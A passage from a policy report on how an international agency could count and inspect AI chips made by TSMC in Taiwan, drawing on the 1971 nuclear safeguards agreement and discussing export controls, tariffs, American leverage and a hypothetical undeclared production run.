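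A new agency could avoid part of the problem by admitting customs territories as well as states, as the World Trade Organization does. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu". The new agency's founders would need Beijing's agreement, though, and Beijing would have more bargaining power than it had in 1971, because an AI agreement without China would be of little use.

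### Taiwan's export controls

Taiwan already has some of the laws that an inspection system would need. Its Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licences for strategic high-tech goods. Since June 2025, Taiwanese companies have needed permission to send such goods to Huawei or to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

The rules for other Chinese buyers are much looser. The control list for China covers only 12 kinds of wafer-making equipment and no chips, and the law has no matching criminal penalty for exporting chips, according to 許 (2026) in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*, a report for Taiwan's public television. In June 2026, Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime, even though American rules ban them. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung have nevertheless charged eight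 people over the illegal shipment of AI servers to China.

The government wants to close this gap. In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to the control list but gave no starting date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports. The controls officials were considering in June would apply to all customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), so smugglers could no longer escape them by using an unlisted company.

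Legislators from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party want to add an article to the act with harsher penalties. The maximum would be ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5–10 million, according to 俄羅斯衛星通訊社's *台灣討論擴大先進半導體對中國大陸出口管制* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Taiwanese press reports. The new article would also cover goods that reach China through a third country. At a legislative hearing on 2 November, the law professor Lin Chin-fu argued that the ministry could achieve the same purpose by lengthening its list instead.

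Neither change had taken effect by early December. On 6 December the economics ministry said it was still "reviewing" wider controls on advanced chips and gave no details, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

Much of the pressure for new rules comes from the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, which the two unofficial offices, AIT and TECRO, signed in February 2026. Under the agreement, Taiwan is to bring its export controls into line with American ones and prosecute smugglers. The text specifically mentions the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States claims control over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the ministry planned to align Taiwan's controls with this rule so that Taiwan would not become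 a loophole. Taiwan has to submit the agreement to its legislature before it can enter into force, according to the *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* from the American trade representative's office (USTR).

Licences would give inspectors a record of buyers and destinations, and the threat of prison would make false paperwork riskier. But the record would cover only sales that need a licence, so it would miss many of the chips that TSMC makes for American companies to use in the United States. An agreement that limited computing power would have to count those chips too. Export controls also do not give inspectors access to the factories.

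Taiwan would have to decide how much of this system to leave to others. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a researcher in Taiwan recommended that the government review companies Washington listed before 2022, but not automatically copy every American decision. At the November hearing, the trade scholar Hsueh Ching-wen favoured technical cooperation with friendly governments and saw no need for an international agreement. Such cooperation may be enough to keep chips out of China, but an agreement that included China would require more, because Beijing would also want to check the count.

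### Trade secrets and foreign inspectors

Taiwan's National Security Act, as amended in 2022, makes it a crime to steal or leak the secrets of "core key technologies" for a foreign country or for China. The penalty is five to twelve years in prison. The government's list of these technologies includes chip production at 14 nanometres and below, which covers every advanced AI chip.

An inspector would probably not break this law by counting wafers with TSMC's permission, but probably would by memorising a machine's settings and passing them to a government. An agreement would therefore have to specify what inspectors may record, and Taiwan might have to amend the act so that inspectors did not risk prosecution for ordinary inspection work.

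The inspectors' nationality would be even more sensitive. Taipei is unlikely to let Chinese citizens into its most advanced fabs, and Beijing is unlikely to trust a team of Americans and Taiwanese. Under IAEA practice, a host government can refuse individual inspectors, which would partly address the problem. An agency could also choose inspectors only from countries that neither make advanced chips nor take sides over Taiwan, though few such countries have many people who know how a fab works. Sealed counters on the machines would reduce the number of visits, as long as both sides had examined the counters beforehand.

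The trade agreement also complicates inspections of chip designs, because it bars Taiwan from requiring American companies to give access to proprietary technology as a condition of doing business there. An exception lets regulators see source code and algorithms for a specific inspection, but it does not mention chip designs. If Taiwan made Nvidia show its designs to inspectors before TSMC could produce its chips, Nvidia might have grounds to object. Checking for required circuits inside the chips might raise this problem, but counting dies would not.

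### Four possible arrangements

The nuclear arrangement could be called verification by proxy. When a party cannot join an agreement, outsiders check that party by working through a state that can join. The table compares this approach with three alternatives. The comparison is this report's own analysis, and the entries on Beijing and Taipei are predictions.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Neutrality | Access | Beijing's likely response | Taiwan's consent |
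| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new agency signs with the United States and Taiwan through AIT and TECRO | A three-way agreement, as in 1971 | Good for the agency, doubtful for the United States | As wide as the agreement allows | Objects to Taiwan's signature but might tolerate it | Likely, since Taiwan signs for itself |
| American officials inspect alone | American export controls and Taipei's permission | Poor | Records of licensed sales; factory visits only with new permission | Opposition, possibly retaliation | Possible, but unpopular with industry |
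| An agency signs a contract with TSMC | Contract law | Good | Only TSMC's sites, on terms it accepts | Probably mild | The government must at least allow it |
| Washington and Beijing agree on inspections in Taiwan | An agreement between the two | Balanced between them, but not towards Taiwan | None unless Taipei cooperates | Support | Unlikely if inspectors come on Beijing's authority |

**A new agency, AIT and TECRO.** AIT and TECRO have made many agreements that governments would normally make. AIT lists two from 2006, one on illicit trafficking in nuclear and radioactive materials and one on the security of shipping containers. The two offices also signed a trade agreement in June 2023, which entered into force in December 2024, according to USTR. Congress approved it, and Taiwan News reports that this made it a congressional-executive agreement, a form the United States also uses for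 trade deals with recognised governments. An agreement on chip inspections could therefore have a firm basis in American law.

It is less clear whether an international agency could sign an agreement with TECRO. In 1971 the IAEA's Director General signed an agreement with a government, and in 1998 the agency only exchanged letters with Taiwan's regulator. If China helped govern the new agency, its officials would probably need Beijing's approval to sign anything with TECRO. They would also lack an existing duty like the one the IAEA's staff cited in 1972.

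Verification by proxy is weaker for chips than it was for plutonium because the United States could have a conflict of interest. It wanted to prevent a Taiwanese bomb, so it had every reason to report what it knew. Under a chip agreement, it would be one of the main parties under inspection, because its companies are among TSMC's largest customers. If it wanted more chips than the agreement allowed, it would have a reason to help Taiwan hide them. China would need a guarantor that gained nothing from a false count, or several guarantors with different interests.

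**Using American inspectors alone** would be the quickest arrangement to set up. The Foreign Direct Product Rule already gives Washington some control over where many Taiwanese chips may go, and Washington is extending that control. 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (2026) describes an American draft rule from November that would require an export licence when the company that designed the chip is in China, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or certain other countries. Such a rule could apply to a customer like Sophgo, whose dies ended up with Huawei. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, has already delayed some orders to Southeast Asia while it waits for licences.

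But control over a sale does not give American officials the right to enter a factory in Taiwan. The new trade agreement reaffirms the right to "compliance visits" in the earlier one, but as part of customs cooperation, which includes action against companies that evade import duties. American officials would need Taipei's permission to count wafers. Taipei might well give it, as it did for inspections of nuclear laboratories in the 1970s, although TSMC would worry about American competitors learning its methods.

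American inspection could help stop smuggling, but it could not support an agreement with China, because Beijing would have little reason to believe a count by its main rival. Beijing already regards the export controls as hostile. On 28 October, its Taiwan Affairs Office blamed risks in the chip supply chain on attempts to hold back Chinese technology companies. Beijing could also retaliate. 商傳媒 reports that China brought in new rules against foreign sanctions in April, and that the economist Wu Chia-hsun expects Taiwanese engineers working in Shanghai to face a higher risk of prosecution or exit bans.

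An inspection agency could avoid the question of Taiwan's status by contracting directly with TSMC. No government would have to sign the contract or agree on what to call Taiwan. The same contract could also cover TSMC's factories in the United States and Japan. TSMC might accept if the members of an AI agreement allowed only certified chips into their data centres, because it would otherwise lose its largest customers.

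A contract with TSMC is a weak basis for inspections that governments must rely on in a crisis. TSMC could end the contract, or break it and pay damages. The contract could not give inspectors legal immunity or stop the Taiwanese government from refusing them visas. TSMC's customers would have to release the company from its confidentiality promises. The contract also would not cover other companies' packaging plants or let inspectors search for undeclared fabs.

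**An arrangement with Beijing.** Scher and colleagues build their plan on an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but the two could not settle inspections in Taiwan on their own. Beijing could not give inspectors access to TSMC's factories, just as it could not have given them access to Taiwan's reactors in 1972. If the agreement's text implied that China was consenting on Taiwan's behalf, Taipei would probably refuse to admit the inspectors.

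American commitments to Taiwan would also get in the way. Dumbaugh summarises assurances that the United States would not mediate between Taiwan and China or become involved in deciding Taiwan's sovereignty. Negotiating with Beijing over who may enter Taiwanese factories would come close to doing both. In the 2026 trade agreement, Taiwan promises not to make any arrangement involving science and technology cooperation with the authorities of "countries of concern", especially on AI. Taipei could cite this clause if it wanted to refuse, although inspection is arguably not cooperation of that kind, and AIT and TECRO could amend the text.

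The most workable arrangement would probably combine parts of these options. Washington and Beijing could agree that inspectors must cover every fab that supplies their data centres, without naming any territory. The agency would then sign with AIT and TECRO, and a contract with TSMC would set out the practical details. Beijing would only have to leave Taiwan's signature unchallenged, not approve it, much as it came to tolerate the nuclear inspections.

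Inspections would also give Beijing a more reliable count of the AI chips American companies receive from Taiwan than Chinese intelligence can estimate. China could not get an inspected count without some arrangement for the island. It is uncertain whether this benefit would outweigh China's objection to a Taiwanese signature. In 1972, China also had an interest in preventing a Taiwanese bomb, but it still rejected the inspections.

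### Adapting the 1971 agreement clause by clause

If an agency signed with AIT and TECRO, the trilateral agreement would be the obvious model. The adaptation below is also this report's own analysis.

| Clause in 1971 | Version for chips | Does it carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory: the agency keeps a list of what it inspects | A register of lithography machines, wafers, dies and finished chips | Yes, but the agency must update it constantly |
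| Joint notification: Washington and Taipei report deliveries together | TSMC, the memory supplier and the buyer's government each report separately | Partly, because the United States is now an interested party |
| Products: plutonium made with listed equipment joins the list | Any AI chip made with a listed machine joins the register | Yes, with exemptions for other chips |
| Suspended and fallback rights: the United States can inspect again if the IAEA cannot | Several states gain a right to inspect if the agency cannot | No, because there is no earlier right to revive |
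| Non-compliance: the Board demands a correction and can report to the UN Security Council | The agency alerts all members within days, and they stop accepting uncertified chips | No, the procedure would have to be new |
| Duration: tied to the American cooperation agreement, with six months' notice | Tied to the AI agreement, with lasting rights over chips already made | Partly |

The inventory would work better for chips than for nuclear material because each die can have its own number, but the old timetable would be far too slow. A fuel delivery can stay unlisted for 44 days, and in that time the fab in the yield example would make more than 600,000 working dies. It would make about 5.2 million between yearly copies of the inventory. Each die would therefore have to be added to the inventory automatically at the wafer test.

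Someone would also have to decide who may read the register. A full list of chips would reveal how many each customer had ordered, which TSMC's customers would not want competitors or a foreign government to know. The agency could keep the details to itself and give governments only totals and a hash of the full register.

Joint notification would need the most careful redesign. Under the nuclear agreement, the United States sent fuel to Taiwan, and the two governments had no common interest in hiding it. AI chips mostly travel the other way, from Taiwan to customers abroad, so the second report would come from the buyer's side. A report from an American buyer would not reassure China. Companies in other countries could provide independent reports. The Dutch company ASML could report where it installs its lithography machines, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung could report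 their memory sales. The Netherlands and South Korea are friendly to the United States, but to falsify the count, Washington would have to persuade both governments and their companies to take part.

The rule on products is the easiest to adapt. A chip agreement could cover every AI chip made with a listed lithography machine, including unreported chips. The Foreign Direct Product Rule is already based on similar reasoning. The drafters would have to define an AI chip and exempt phone processors, much as the nuclear rules exempt small quantities of material. They would also have to revise the definition often, because a company could redesign a chip to fall just outside it.

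Fallback safeguards do not carry over to chip production, because the United States has never had a general right to inspect TSMC's fabs. An agreement could create one, but China would then know that if the inspection agency broke down, its rival would take over the count. Giving the right to several states together would be fairer. Those states would need trained inspectors ready at short notice, since a gap of even a few weeks would leave hundreds of thousands of dies uncounted.

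The clause on non-compliance would not work for chips because it depended on institutions that a chip agency would not have. It would also be too slow, since used fuel stays in a pond for years but chips can leave the island in a day. The 2026 trade agreement is no better as a model, because either side may respond to a breach under its own law after consultations "when practicable", and no arbitrator or outside body decides who is right. A chip agency would need the power to declare a shipment uncertified immediately, and TSMC could appeal mistakes afterwards.

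The agency would need lasting rights over chips already made, like those the 1971 agreement gives it over plutonium already produced. The 2026 trade agreement also has a six-month notice period, during which the example fab would make about 2.6 million working dies. If the agency's rights ended with the agreement, a government could give notice, keep buying, and hold all of those chips free of inspection once it left. With lasting rights, the chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction, but the agency would still need access to the countries where they were running.

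## Whether American leverage would work for chips

Like the IAEA, a chip inspection agency could report a violation but could not make Taiwan correct it. In the nuclear case, Washington applied the pressure, and Taiwan could not risk losing American protection and reactor fuel. The United States still has a great deal of influence over Taiwan, but that influence would be harder to use over chips, because American companies would suffer if production stopped, and one of them might be the violator.

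### The levers then and now

| Lever | 1976–1988 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security support | A defence treaty until the end of 1979, and arms sales | Arms sales, but no defence treaty |
| A vital input | Reactors and their fuel, under American export licences | American chipmaking tools and design software |
| Market access | Washington threatened nuclear exports, not tariffs | Tariffs, with an exemption for chips that go to American data centres |
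| Taiwan's alternatives | European nuclear suppliers, but no other protector | Few buyers could replace American companies, which have few other suppliers |

American protection probably mattered most in the nuclear case. The Institute for Science and International Security points out in its summary of Albright and Stricker's book that Taiwan gave up its weapons work without settling its conflict with China and without fully trusting the United States to guarantee its survival. The alternative was to defend itself without American help. The institute concludes that a powerful ally may have more leverage than it believes, provided it keeps up the pressure.

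Taiwan still needs American arms, so Washington could in theory threaten to withhold them over a false chip count. Taipei would have good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out would weaken the defence of the factories that supply American companies. It could also leave the American military short of chips for its weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* describes Washington's fear that such a shortage would make it unable to fight a war over Taiwan.

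Reactor fuel was much easier to withhold. A power reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a delayed fuel licence would have worried Taiwan's government long before it affected the electricity supply. The delay would have harmed very few people outside Taiwan.

The nearest equivalents for chips are manufacturing tools and design software. American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that fabs use alongside ASML's, and Synopsys and Cadence sell much of the software for designing advanced chips. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* argues that American export rules give Washington increasing leverage over TSMC, and that Taiwan accepts this in the hope of a stronger American commitment to its defence.

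Cutting off tools and software would work quickly, because fabs constantly need spare parts and servicing, but it would also stop production for Nvidia, Apple and AMD. Washington could threaten a smaller step, such as refusing licences for the machines in one new building, which would delay future chips without stopping current ones.

China could also withhold materials that chipmakers need, since its companies supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. If Beijing suspected a false count, it could put pressure on Taiwan directly.

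Taiwan has few alternatives to the American market. China would buy AI chips, but selling them there would strengthen the country that threatens Taiwan. The Global Taiwan Institute adds that TSMC's American subsidies prevent it from expanding production in China.

### Tariffs and the January 2026 deal

AIT and TECRO signed a memorandum on trade and investment on 15 January 2026, a month before the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* sets out the memorandum's terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States capped its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 per cent.

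Chips come under a separate law, Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. The memorandum promises duty-free quotas to Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States. A company may import up to 2.5 times its new factory's planned capacity duty-free during construction, and up to 1.5 times its capacity once the factory is complete.

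Suppose the new fab will process 20,000 wafers a month. While building it, the company could import the output of 50,000 wafers a month free of Section 232 duty. Afterwards it could import the output of 30,000, which together with the 20,000 made in America would again total 50,000. Customs officials will need figures for both imports and capacity to apply these quotas, and inspectors could compare those figures with the records of the fabs in Taiwan.

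The wider chip tariff these quotas are meant for did not yet exist in late November. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said then that Washington had not announced the rate, but that Taiwan had secured zero duty within the quota and no more than 15 per cent outside it (謝, 2026, *美國「232調查」 鄭麗君：無人機獲15%不疊加為全球最低*). In May she had asked Washington to clarify how the quotas would work (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

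A narrower tariff of 25 per cent has applied to certain advanced chips since January, but it exempts imports for American data centres. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that, because of this exemption, $143.2 billion worth of processing units entered the United States almost duty-free in the first half of 2026. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but Stan (2026) reports in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that the government had not published it by late August.

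Washington is also considering tariffs under Section 301 of another trade law, which covers unfair trade practices. A November proposal would put tariffs of up to 15 per cent on Taiwanese goods but exempt chips, computers and servers, according to SETN's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記*. An alternative would set the maximum at 25 per cent. A hearing will be held in January 2027.

These exemptions show how little Washington wants to tax the chips that an AI agreement would count. A 25 per cent duty on all $143.2 billion of those imports would have cost $35.8 billion in six months, and American importers would have had to pay it first. Washington has also promised Taiwan low tariffs in return for investment. If it raised those tariffs to punish a false count, Taiwanese companies might reconsider the factories they had agreed to build.

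### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. The latest $100 billion, announced in July, would bring the number of chip and packaging facilities to 12, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). At a ceremony on 4 December, President Trump put the total investment at $365 billion, but TSMC said the total had not changed, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

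Only one of the fabs is making chips in volume. It has used a 4-nanometre-class process since late 2024, and its yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. The second is due to start volume production of more advanced 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027. TSMC moved this up from 2028 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

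According to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, the third fab is due to receive its equipment in September 2027 and to reach volume production by the end of the decade. By July, TSMC had begun preparing the site for a fourth fab. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December without giving a production date. It started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year, so AI dies from the existing fab still need to be packaged elsewhere.

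American companies will therefore still depend on Taiwan for some years, even with TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Taiwanese firms make more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Global Taiwan Institute doubts that TSMC's American fabs could operate without support from its main sites in Taiwan, where much of its research and leadership will remain.

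Because of this dependence, a shutdown like that of the TRR in 1977 would be expensive for the United States if Washington demanded one at a fab. The fab in the yield example makes 434,000 working dies a month. Chips made from those dies would sell for roughly $13.6 billion at the H100 price of about $31,000 given by Scher and colleagues. The United States lost nothing comparable when the TRR stopped. Each new fab in Arizona would reduce the loss from a shutdown in Taiwan and make American threats more believable.

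Many people in Taiwan fear this. They believe other countries have a stronger reason to defend the island while those countries need its chips, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said he wants to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Cheng called the goal unrealistic, and the head of Taiwan's science council said the island would not let its industry be "hollowed out".

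The "silicon shield" may matter less than its supporters think. The Global Taiwan Institute argues that it explains neither why Taiwan remains independent nor why China wants to take the island. But Taiwanese voters could still oppose an agreement limiting chip production if they believed it would make them less safe.

### A decision that Taiwan's leader cannot make in secret

Chiang Ching-kuo could accept the American demands of 1977 without telling the public. A president of Taiwan today would have to defend a similar concession in public and probably win a vote in the legislature.

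That could take a long time. The legislature passed the 2026 budget in August 2026, after a record delay of 266 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). In February its deputy speaker said it should be able to approve the American tariff agreement that month, the Taipei Times reported, but the agreement was still pending at the end of May, according to NTD's *US Cuts Tariffs on Select Taiwan Goods, but Chip Question Remains Open*.

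Chip production is an especially hard subject for such a vote. During the 2022 elections, politicians from the opposition Kuomintang accused the ruling Democratic Progressive Party of "gifting" TSMC to the United States. The Stimson Center says that Washington's forceful efforts to move chip production have since reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States. Any demand to let foreigners count TSMC's wafers could look like another step toward handing the company to the United States.

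Public debate would also have advantages. TSMC's engineers could read the rules they had to follow, unlike most of INER's staff after 1977. Opposition politicians and journalists could expose a false count. An agreement that had passed the legislature would be harder for officials to ignore than Chiang's private promises were.

Taiwan would have to approve the penalties before anyone broke the rules. If its legislature had to debate each response after a violation, the chips would be in use long before it voted.

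### Buyer, competitor and enforcer

American pressure on Taiwan made sense in the nuclear case because Taiwan was the suspect. But TSMC makes chips for other companies, so the most likely violator of a limit on computing power is a customer that wants more chips than the limit allows. That customer could be a Chinese company using a front, as in the Sophgo case, or an American company acting with the US government's approval.

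If the American government itself wanted the extra chips, its leverage over Taiwan would make cheating easier. Taiwan's dependence on the United States made it hard to refuse Vance in 1978, and would also make it hard to refuse an American request to leave an order off the register.

In the 1970s Washington and Beijing disagreed about Taiwan but had a common interest in keeping it from getting the bomb. Burr describes the Nixon and Ford administrations as "hypersensitive" about Taiwanese nuclear research. They feared that a weapons programme would upset relations with China and might test American promises to defend the island.

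Washington and Beijing even shared a limited amount of information at meetings called "Opera Organizations", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's summary of Albright and Stricker's book. Beijing publicly rejected the inspections in 1972, so these exchanges suggest that it was willing to learn about Taiwan's programme from Washington as long as it did not have to endorse the arrangement.

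Washington has several conflicting interests in chips. American companies buy them from TSMC, but the government subsidises TSMC's American competitor Intel and wants production to move to the United States. Trump has claimed that Taiwan "took" America's chip industry, a claim an American scholar disputed in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026). Washington also enforces the export rules that keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers.

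Beijing would have strong reasons to reject such a guarantor. It would be letting inspectors into its own fabs in return for a count in Taiwan that its main rival could influence. If American officials could see the register, they could use it to find front companies and tighten their export controls, so China would be helping to enforce controls aimed at it. Taiwan's signature would give China little extra protection, because Taiwan depends on the United States.

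Involving other countries would not fully remove these doubts. The Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies could supply independent figures for machines and memory, both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group to secure the AI supply chain. The Stimson Center also notes that the United States has withdrawn from 66 international organisations, which would give Beijing grounds to doubt that Washington would stay in a new one.

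The best reply is that the United States could be responsible for getting Taiwan to cooperate while a neutral agency did the counting. The agency's inspectors would install the counters, choose the samples and report to every member at the same time. The United States could not change the figures or see individual orders.

Inspections would also have to cover American and Chinese fabs on the same terms. This would give Beijing some leverage too, because it could suspend access to its fabs if Washington obstructed inspections in Taiwan. American negotiators would get a count of the AI chips that China makes for itself, which they cannot get through export controls.

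TSMC makes chips in Arizona, where nobody disputes which government is in charge, so the agency could test its methods there before using them in Taiwan. It could also compare yields for the same process at the two sites. If TSMC reported a much lower yield in Taiwan, inspectors would have a reason to look closely at the rejected dies. The comparison would not reveal a false yield if TSMC reported the same one at both sites.

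This reply is more convincing about counting chips than about enforcing limits on them. Neutral inspectors could prove that an American company had too many chips, but they could not make the US government take the excess away. The Institute for Science and International Security concludes from the nuclear case that the United States should seek its own inspection rights in similar agreements. For chips, such a right would make China less likely to join. China might accept the United States as one of several guarantors but would have little reason to accept it as the only one.

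### An unreported production run

Suppose an agreement limits how many AI chips each country's companies may buy. At the fab in the yield example, sealed counters on the lithography machines show that 11,000 wafers started production in a month, but TSMC's register lists 10,000. At a 70 per cent yield, the 1,000 unlisted wafers would contain 43,400 working dies, enough for about 2,700 groups of 16.

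Wafers take months to finish, so inspectors who compared the figures every week might find the extra wafers before they contained any working dies. Here they compare the figures after 400 of the 1,000 wafers, carrying about 17,000 working dies, have already gone to a packaging plant. The other 600 are still in the fab.

The agency seals the 600 wafers and is supposed to notify every member within days. Its staff may hesitate, because a false alarm would hurt TSMC's share price and their reputation. American officials may also ask them to settle the matter quietly, as the United States did with Taiwan in 1988. If China later learned that the agency had waited, it would have reason to distrust every previous count. The agency could limit this risk by reporting the discrepancy at once without accusing anyone.

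TSMC now has to explain the extra wafers, and the explanation may be innocent. Engineers run test wafers, and they sometimes strip a badly printed layer and print it again, so a counter could count the same wafer twice. But the inspectors can see the 600 sealed wafers, which carry the design of an American cloud company's AI chip.

The company says the chips are for a secret military project and the agreement does not cover them. Inspectors would find this hard to disprove, like INER's civilian cover stories. If the agreement exempted military chips without requiring anyone to count them, the investigation would probably end here.

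If the agreement has no such exemption, the next step depends on the US government. It would act quickly against a front for a Chinese buyer, and TSMC would probably stop the shipments itself, as it did with Sophgo. If the buyer is American, the US government has all the legal power it needs but may not want to use it, and could urge Taipei to accept the company's explanation. Threatening Taiwan with tariffs or a loss of arms would be pointless, because the buyer broke the limit and Taiwan has no power over the buyer once the chips have left.

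Other members would then have to pressure the United States. China could cut exports of gallium and germanium, but that would hurt TSMC and all its customers, including those that had followed the rules. South Korea could ask its memory makers to stop supplying the American company, but it might be reluctant to do that to an ally over 43,400 dies.

The remedy is simplest for the 600 wafers under seal, which the agency can either destroy or add to the register and count against the buyer's limit. If the packaging plant still has the other dies, the agency can hold them too. If they are already running in an American data centre, only the American authorities can remove them.

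Members could instead deduct the chips from the buyer's next allowance. The whole run equals about three days of the fab's output, so nobody would have to close a factory. But if the buyer lost only as many chips as it had gained, it would have risked nothing by cheating. Deducting two or three times as many would penalize the buyer, as long as TSMC refused to fill the cancelled orders and Washington did not press TSMC to fill them. If Washington did press TSMC, China could stop admitting inspectors to its own fabs, and neither side would have a count of the other's chips.
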